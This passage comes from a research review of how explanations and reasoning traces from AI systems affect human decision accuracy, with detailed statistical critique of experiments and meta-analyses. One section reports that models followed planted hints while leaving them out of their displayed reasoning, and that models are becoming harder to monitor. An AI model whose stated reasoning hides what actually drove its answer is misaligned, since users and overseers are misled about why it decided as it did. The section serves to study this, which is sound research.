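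There is some other evidence that doctors read such text more critically than lay people do. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave uniformly favourable ratings to medical answers from several language models, while five physicians rated some models clearly higher than others. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones lay people found harder to understand. These were ratings from very few people, so they are weak evidence about decisions.

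The dermatology study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, emphasises that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before deciding for themselves. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, so that difference amounts to about four people. Once participants had seen the photograph both with and without the AI, the order made no detectable difference to accuracy in either experiment.

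### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists did better with longer explanations. The experiment asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases in their own words, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

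| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 alone | Improvement over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct, and the figures for the list refer to its top diagnosis.

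Radiologists who were given step-by-step arguments were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But the researchers gave GPT-4 a different instruction for each format, which changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. One group therefore had better advice, as with the two glaucoma models. If radiologists follow about 90% of correct advice, an AI that is five points more accurate raises their accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on how often they diagnose correctly themselves when the AI is wrong.

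Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. First, they ran a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step arguments still had an advantage. Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step arguments and 89.6% with short answers, but the difference was not significant. The researchers point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most, but it also excludes those where the groups received advice of different quality.

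Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step arguments as with short answers, but they accepted right diagnoses more often with the arguments. These figures suggest the researchers are wrong to conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists given a list of five diagnoses did much worse when the advice was wrong, perhaps because they stopped looking for diagnoses that weren't on the list. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

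*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that a diagnostic model's confidence in its reasoning was unrelated to whether it was right. The researchers inferred that showing physicians this reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, but they did not test this.

### Revealing the answer before the explanation

In the staged experiment mentioned earlier, from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every stage. The explanation was text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one half of the session and a heatmap from a different model in the other.

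| | Own answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when the students saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. Each student worked on the same puzzle at every stage, so differences in skill or puzzle difficulty can't explain the changes.

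The explanations didn't help the students catch mistakes either. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Because the stages came in a fixed order, there is some doubt about whether the explanation caused the rise in confidence. By the last stage, the students had already looked at the puzzle twice, and a third look might have made them more confident even without an explanation. A comparison group that took the third look without one would settle this. The order of the two halves may have mattered too. Early in the session, students who began with text scored 43.1% and those who began with heatmaps scored 20.0%, but with so few people the gap could reflect differences between the students.

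The screen also showed students a misleading figure for the AI's past accuracy, about 76%, which was a rough average of two models. The model that produced the heatmaps was right on 87.9% of test puzzles, while Claude solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles (62.5%), so students who relied on the 76% figure would have trusted Claude too much.

*Graphionale* (2026) has participants answer a question, read a language model's reasoning without an explicit recommendation, and then revise their answer. For five of the 15 questions, the reasoning comes from a wrong answer. Because participants can't just copy a conclusion, they have a reason to work through the argument, but the reasoning may still make the model's answer obvious.

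In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the kind of explanation had no substantial effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The task mattered more, and the match was better when people predicted census incomes than when they made predictions about students.

### When written explanations helped most

After the puzzle experiment, the same researchers compared separate groups that each saw all their information at once. On visual puzzles, the AI's answers again helped the 100 participants a great deal, while explanations had no detectable benefit. The result was very different when 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six.

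| What people saw | Correct answers | Right advice accepted | Right answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted more correct advice and recovered from more wrong advice. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations found the right answer in only 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong.

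The researchers suggest that text suits a verbal task. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits the argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. But the two experiments also differed in the model and the quality of its explanations, so the kind of task may not be the reason for their different results.

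The expert explanations in the new experiment came from a study by Bansal and colleagues, which had found no significant benefit from explanations on law-school questions. Perhaps ChatGPT-5 explained the questions better. The new result needs replication because each group had only 20 people and the AI made only four mistakes. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The percentages are consistent, since 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 gives 72.5.

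### Whether displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks more like a record of the model's work than an explanation written afterwards does.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers planted misleading hints in questions, such as a supposed expert opinion. Models sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and acknowledged it only when the researchers asked. Instructing models to disclose hints raised disclosure to 85–90% in a test of seven kinds of hint. But in another test, a similar instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of hints followed from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing attention to the hints may have made them more influential.

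Reading a trace may therefore not reveal why a model answered as it did. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Most users see only a summary of the reasoning trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't show the full one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested both forms using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education, who could follow the material but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the AI, DeepSeek R1, had solved correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

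| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly along with acceptance of right ones.

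The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups, so every kind of text seems to have helped a little. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about seven points, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

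Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Unconvincing traces may have helped people notice mistakes, but people may also have found traces less helpful on problems where the mistake was easier to see.

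### Finding a flaw in the steps

A reasoning trace can warn people of an error only if they notice the error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked people whether they agreed with the model and trusted it. People who spotted the error reported much less agreement and trust, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. It isn't clear whether missing the error led people to agree, because agreeing with the conclusion may also have stopped some of them from looking for errors.

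The layout of the reasoning affects how easily people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including a direct answer, a simple sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then added one error to some of the solutions. Participants had to find the faulty step and say what kind of error it was.

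People preferred reasoning written as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but were better at finding errors in a simple sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also more often saw errors in correct reasoning. They trusted those formats highly and were less willing to check them. This resembles the experiment on fat in meals, where people caught fewer mistakes with the explanation they trusted more. Finding a planted error is a different task from deciding whether to use an answer. Only 27 of the 140 candidate problems were kept, because the model had to solve each one in every format, so the results may not carry over to problems it has trouble solving.

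### Why people might defer to displayed reasoning

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how such text leads people to defer to a model. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem to think. The researchers argue that this isn't enough to make anyone defer to it, just as nobody would let a random stranger calculate a drug dose just because strangers can think. People defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do. Displayed reasoning therefore makes a model seem like something people could defer to, but doesn't necessarily make them defer more.

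This argument has no experiment behind it, though it would explain why members of the public made so many mistakes when they followed written explanations of skin photographs. Lack and colleagues also use it to recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, which goes further than the evidence. In the exam experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem had the most reason to think the AI knew better. They judged 46.7% of these problems correctly when shown only the answer and 58.9% when shown the full trace. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 54.3% to 43.9%. These subgroups are small, but they give no sign that displayed reasoning harmed the people most dependent on it.

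### Showing the evidence instead

A system can also show people the documents behind an answer, so that they don't have to rely on the model's account of them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues studied this in *Show me the evidence* (2026), with 208 people who checked eight factual claims. A language model judged each claim true or false, stated its certainty, and was right half the time. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty. Everyone could click to open the two documents the model had used.

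The model answered "false", with 31% certainty, to a claim that wind turbines never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. According to its explanation, the claim misrepresented a quotation. The full quotation was that a well-placed turbine could generate that much energy within three years. A reader could open the document and confirm this.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. The three groups made good choices 68% to 70% of the time, counting both using a correct verdict and researching a wrong one as good choices. Doing more research had no drawback for participants, but a working fact-checker has to limit it.

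People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those without a written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups), so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. Some participants said they spotted errors by comparing the explanations with the documents.

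Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully whichever explanation they saw. That is plausible, but every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access helped. The experiment also made the documents unusually easy to read by placing them in the same window. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced overreliance even though people clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have worked partly by making some answers look more credible than others, since the researchers had chosen reliable sources.

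Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources to prevent this, but participants looked for other signs of quality. Some took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, although unreliable documents can contain them too. An experiment that withheld the documents from half of each group would show how much the documents help, and whether an explanation is more dangerous when participants have nothing to check it against.

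## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects than a typical experiment because it combines many experiments into one estimate. In Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, people given AI advice with an explanation did slightly better than people given the same kind of advice without one, but weaknesses in the studies may account for some of the difference.

### How pooling works

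Experiments measure accuracy on different tasks, so a meta-analyst first converts every result to a common unit. Haag used Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores.

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If people average 77% with explanations and 75% without, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about 0.2.

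The pooled effect is a weighted average of these results:

pooled g = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²).

Here v is the variance due to the limited number of participants, and τ² is the variance of the true effect between experiments. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.40 in an experiment with 50 people per group and zero in one with 200 per group. Their values of v are about 0.04 and 0.01. If explanations had the same true effect everywhere, τ² would be zero, the larger experiment would get four times the weight, and the pooled effect would be 0.08. If τ² were 0.03, the larger experiment would get only 1.75 times the weight, and the pooled effect would be 0.15. Haag let the true effect vary between experiments because the tasks and explanations differed so much.

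Real variation in the effect is called heterogeneity. The usual measure, I², is the percentage of the variation between results that chance differences among participants can't explain. It doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are, so if every experiment were very large, I² could be close to 100% even if the true effects differed only slightly.

### The average benefit of an explanation

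Haag found 27 suitable articles, which reported 33 studies. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Results pooled | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent assistance vs no AI | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] | 86% |
| Transparent vs black-box assistance | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] | 50% |

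Only the second row measures what explanations add. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without them is

Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.09 / 1.41) ≈ 52.5%,

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. For the comparison with no AI, it is about 64%.

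Individual scores on the defendant cases used by Alufaisan and colleagues had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would equal 0.8 percentage points on those cases, or less than half a case out of fifty.

When Haag left out the studies one at a time, the pooled effect stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, so no single study was responsible for the result. The confidence interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the 68 results come from at most 33 studies and the model treats results from the same study as separate evidence, even though they share a task and an AI. Haag partly corrected for this by dividing each comparison group among the results that used it.

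The kind of explanation made no clear difference (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which facts mattered most, 0.07 for those that give similar examples and −0.02 for those that describe what would have changed the prediction.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. It found that people performed better with explained AI than without AI, but that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions. According to Haag, the estimated effect of explanations was about as small as in the newer synthesis, but not statistically significant. Tripling the number of articles therefore made the estimate more precise without changing its size much. The two syntheses also overlap, since Haag took some missing standard deviations from the earlier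 one.

Schemmer and colleagues also found that people working with AI tended to perform better on text. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, restates this as a finding that explanations are more effective for text than for tables, which is a stronger claim. People may have done better because the AI's advice was more useful on text, as it was with the fake hotel reviews.

### Weaker studies reported larger benefits

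Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that a flaw in how researchers ran or reported the study distorted its result. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The main problems were missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups, exclusions of participants after assignment, and signs of selective reporting.

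| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations over black-box assistance |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 [−0.04, 0.14] |
| Some concerns | 0.11 [−0.04, 0.25] |
| High | 0.28 [0.11, 0.45] |
| All except high | 0.07 [−0.01, 0.15] |

The differences between the first three rows are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Haag also describes the effect in the "some concerns" row as significant, but its interval includes zero.

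If poor methods caused the larger effects, the low-risk estimate of 0.05 is the best guide. With an effect that small, someone with explanations would have a 51.4% chance of outscoring someone without them. However, only four studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the task. In the comparison with no AI, the effect was instead larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns about bias (0.37).

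Haag also rated studies as low-risk if their only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan, because preregistration is uncommon in much of this research. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one. Even the low-risk studies could therefore report somewhat exaggerated effects.

### What the average leaves out

Haag rejected 47 articles for unsuitable designs, and 27 remained. Most of the rejected designs were within-subjects, which Haag excluded because learning can carry over between conditions. A study like the one by Kraft and colleagues, in which all eight sleep specialists worked in every condition, could not qualify.

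The pool also excludes tasks where people estimate a number, such as the price of an apartment, and tasks where they guess the AI's answer. It omits explanations that people saw only after a task, as preparation for the next one. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the average is weak evidence about inherently interpretable models. The comparison groups differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence.

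The experiments by Senoner and colleagues with factory workers and radiologists are not in the pool either. Their published results correspond to effects of about 1.0 and 0.5. Including them with the same weighting as the other studies would raise the average from 0.09 to roughly 0.11. The larger effect would change the average little because it comes from only 48 people.

Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. If this happens mostly with small studies, the small studies that do get published will show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line:

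effect = a + b × standard error.

Without the pattern, b would be zero. Haag found a b of 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 1.07, and concluded that selective publication was unlikely to have biased the results.

That conclusion is too strong. An experiment with 50 people per group has a standard error of about 0.2, so with a b of 0.27, such experiments would exaggerate the effect by about 0.05, more than half of the pooled benefit. At the upper end of the interval, the exaggeration would be 0.21. The test therefore can't rule out a bias large enough to account for the whole benefit. It also wouldn't detect selective reporting that was equally common in small and large studies.

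### Teams compared with the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues tested for complementary performance, in which a human-AI team beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. Most of the effects came from decision tasks, but about a tenth came from creative tasks such as writing.

| Experiments | Effects | Team vs better of human or AI | Team vs human alone |
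|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 [−0.39, −0.07] | 0.64 [0.53, 0.74] |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 [−0.43, −0.06] | 0.62 [0.51, 0.73] |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 [−0.41, −0.01] | 0.65 [0.52, 0.78] |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 [−0.71, −0.37] | 0.74 [0.63, 0.85] |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 [0.28, 0.65] | 0.40 [0.25, 0.54] |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The average gain over people alone may be overestimated, because the researchers found signs that studies with large gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

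Teams with explanations had almost the same results as teams without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. The table only weakly supports this advice, because it compares groups of experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and its intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit of 0.09. Haag's comparison is better evidence, because each result comes from people who did the same task with and without explanations.

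The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same kind of AI assistance for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% and the team scored 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73% and the team scored 90%.

People who are worse at the task than the AI can correct fewer of its mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect they are also worse at judging when to trust it.

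### Feedback on outcomes

People can't easily learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-analysed the same 370 effects according to whether participants learned the correct answers during the main task. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this outcome feedback, usually after every case.

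The table shows their estimates for the human-AI team compared with the better of the human or AI alone. The intervals are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 [−0.18, 0.48] | −0.02 [−0.41, 0.28] |
| No outcome feedback | −0.31 [−0.48, −0.11] | −0.14 [−0.40, 0.10] |

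Among experiments with explanations, those with feedback had better results by an estimated 0.60 [0, 0.94]. The evidence favoured a model in which feedback made a difference over one in which it didn't by 21 to 1. Among experiments without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve teamwork only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who sees an explanation and then the right answer can learn which explanations go with mistakes.

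However, none of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so this is a comparison across studies. The positive estimate comes from only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. The number of effects with explanations is also uncertain, since Berger and colleagues count 172 and Vaccaro and colleagues count 142.

The experiments with both features give another reason for doubt. In those by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, the black-box groups got the same feedback as the groups with explanations and did about as well. Bansal and colleagues also chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes it easier for a team to outperform both the AI alone and the person alone.

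To check for such confounds, Berger and colleagues added to their model each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The direction of the results didn't change, but ten papers are too few to separate the effects of several characteristics. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both, or neither.

Even if feedback makes explanations useful, many workplaces can't provide it promptly, and for some decisions, such as blocked purchases, it may never come.

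### When heatmaps helped

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps, also called saliency maps, from 52 publications. In 47 of these studies, researchers compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps helped in 26 of the 47, hurt in 14 and had no effect in 33. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had different results for different conditions or measures.

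These counts don't show how large the effects were. A study that found an overall benefit but harm in one condition counts as both a benefit and a cost. Just over half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the benefits and costs may be due to chance. Müller therefore puts more weight on when heatmaps helped than on how often they did.

| What people had to do | Result with heatmaps |
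|---|---|
| Find a bias or fault in the AI | Usually better |
| Learn how the AI tells similar leaves apart | Better |
| Understand why the AI confuses similar classes | No better |
| Classify everyday images | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, such as bird species or medical scans | Rarely better |
| Learn new categories from heatmaps, then take a test | Better |

Explanations helped most consistently in studies where people evaluated the AI itself. In two experiments, for example, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they didn't reject it completely. This supports Rudin's argument that explanations can expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image. But finding a fault in a model is a job for developers and auditors, and it is a different task from deciding whether a particular patient is ill.

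The evidence was much less favourable for decisions about the image. Heatmaps usually didn't help medical experts classify scans, and they didn't make specialists more accurate at recognising mines in sonar images. Two studies reported benefits in ordinary image classification, but they compared heatmaps with chance or with randomly chosen parts of the image, which are easy baselines to beat.

In one exception, a particular kind of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose their moves, while two other kinds made their choices worse. Müller's explanation is that heatmaps can help when the main difficulty is knowing where to look. The circuit-board experiment fits this explanation, since workers had only seconds to find a faulty component. Heatmaps didn't help people estimate someone's exact age from a photograph, because people already know to look at the wrinkles and the hard part is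 turning them into a number.

Heatmaps mostly helped people assess the AI when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it was using the wrong features, but they helped people classify images only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, heatmaps could lead people to repeat its mistake, and in one study even medical experts saw disease in normal images. There were exceptions, and in the 2025 journal version Müller summarizes the findings more cautiously, saying only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results.

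### Little effect, or opposite effects that cancel

Haag's average of 0.09 could mean that explanations seldom change how well people decide, or that they help a lot in some experiments and do a lot of harm in others. The heterogeneity figures help to distinguish these possibilities.

Haag doesn't report how widely the true effects vary, but a rough estimate is possible. The pooled effect has a standard error of 0.038. If the 68 results had about equal weight, the variance of a single result would be about 68 × 0.038², or 0.1. With an I² of 50%, half of this variance comes from differences in the true effects, so their standard deviation is about √0.05, or 0.22.

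On that estimate, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between about −0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. Explanations would do at least slight harm in about a third of the comparisons.

Much of this variation comes from a few unusual results. When Haag removed the five most extreme estimates, I² fell from 50% to 15%, while the average barely changed (0.10). The same calculation then gives a range of about −0.1 to 0.3. This range is probably too narrow, because removing the extremes makes any set of results look more uniform, and about three of 68 results would be that extreme by chance. But neither range suggests that many large benefits and equally large harms are cancelling out in the average.

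The results of Vaccaro and colleagues vary much more. Their I² is 97.7%, and the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, roughly five times the estimate for explanations. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to how a particular team will compare with its better member. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both baselines in 44% of the 315 effects. But this variation is in the effect of combining people with AI, not of explaining the AI's advice.

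Each experiment could still contain large opposite effects that these figures can't detect. Haag pooled total accuracy, which combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations helped the public when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. A hundred experiments like this, with an AI just accurate enough for the two effects to cancel, would produce an average close to zero and almost no heterogeneity, even though the explanations had changed many decisions.

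The small average is therefore good evidence that explanations seldom change total accuracy much in the kinds of experiments Haag pooled, but it isn't evidence that people ignore them. Pooling accuracy separately for right and wrong advice would show how often benefits and harms cancel out, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that many experiments measure only overall accuracy. Haag also couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy changes the effect of explanations, because most studies didn't report the necessary figures or were too similar.
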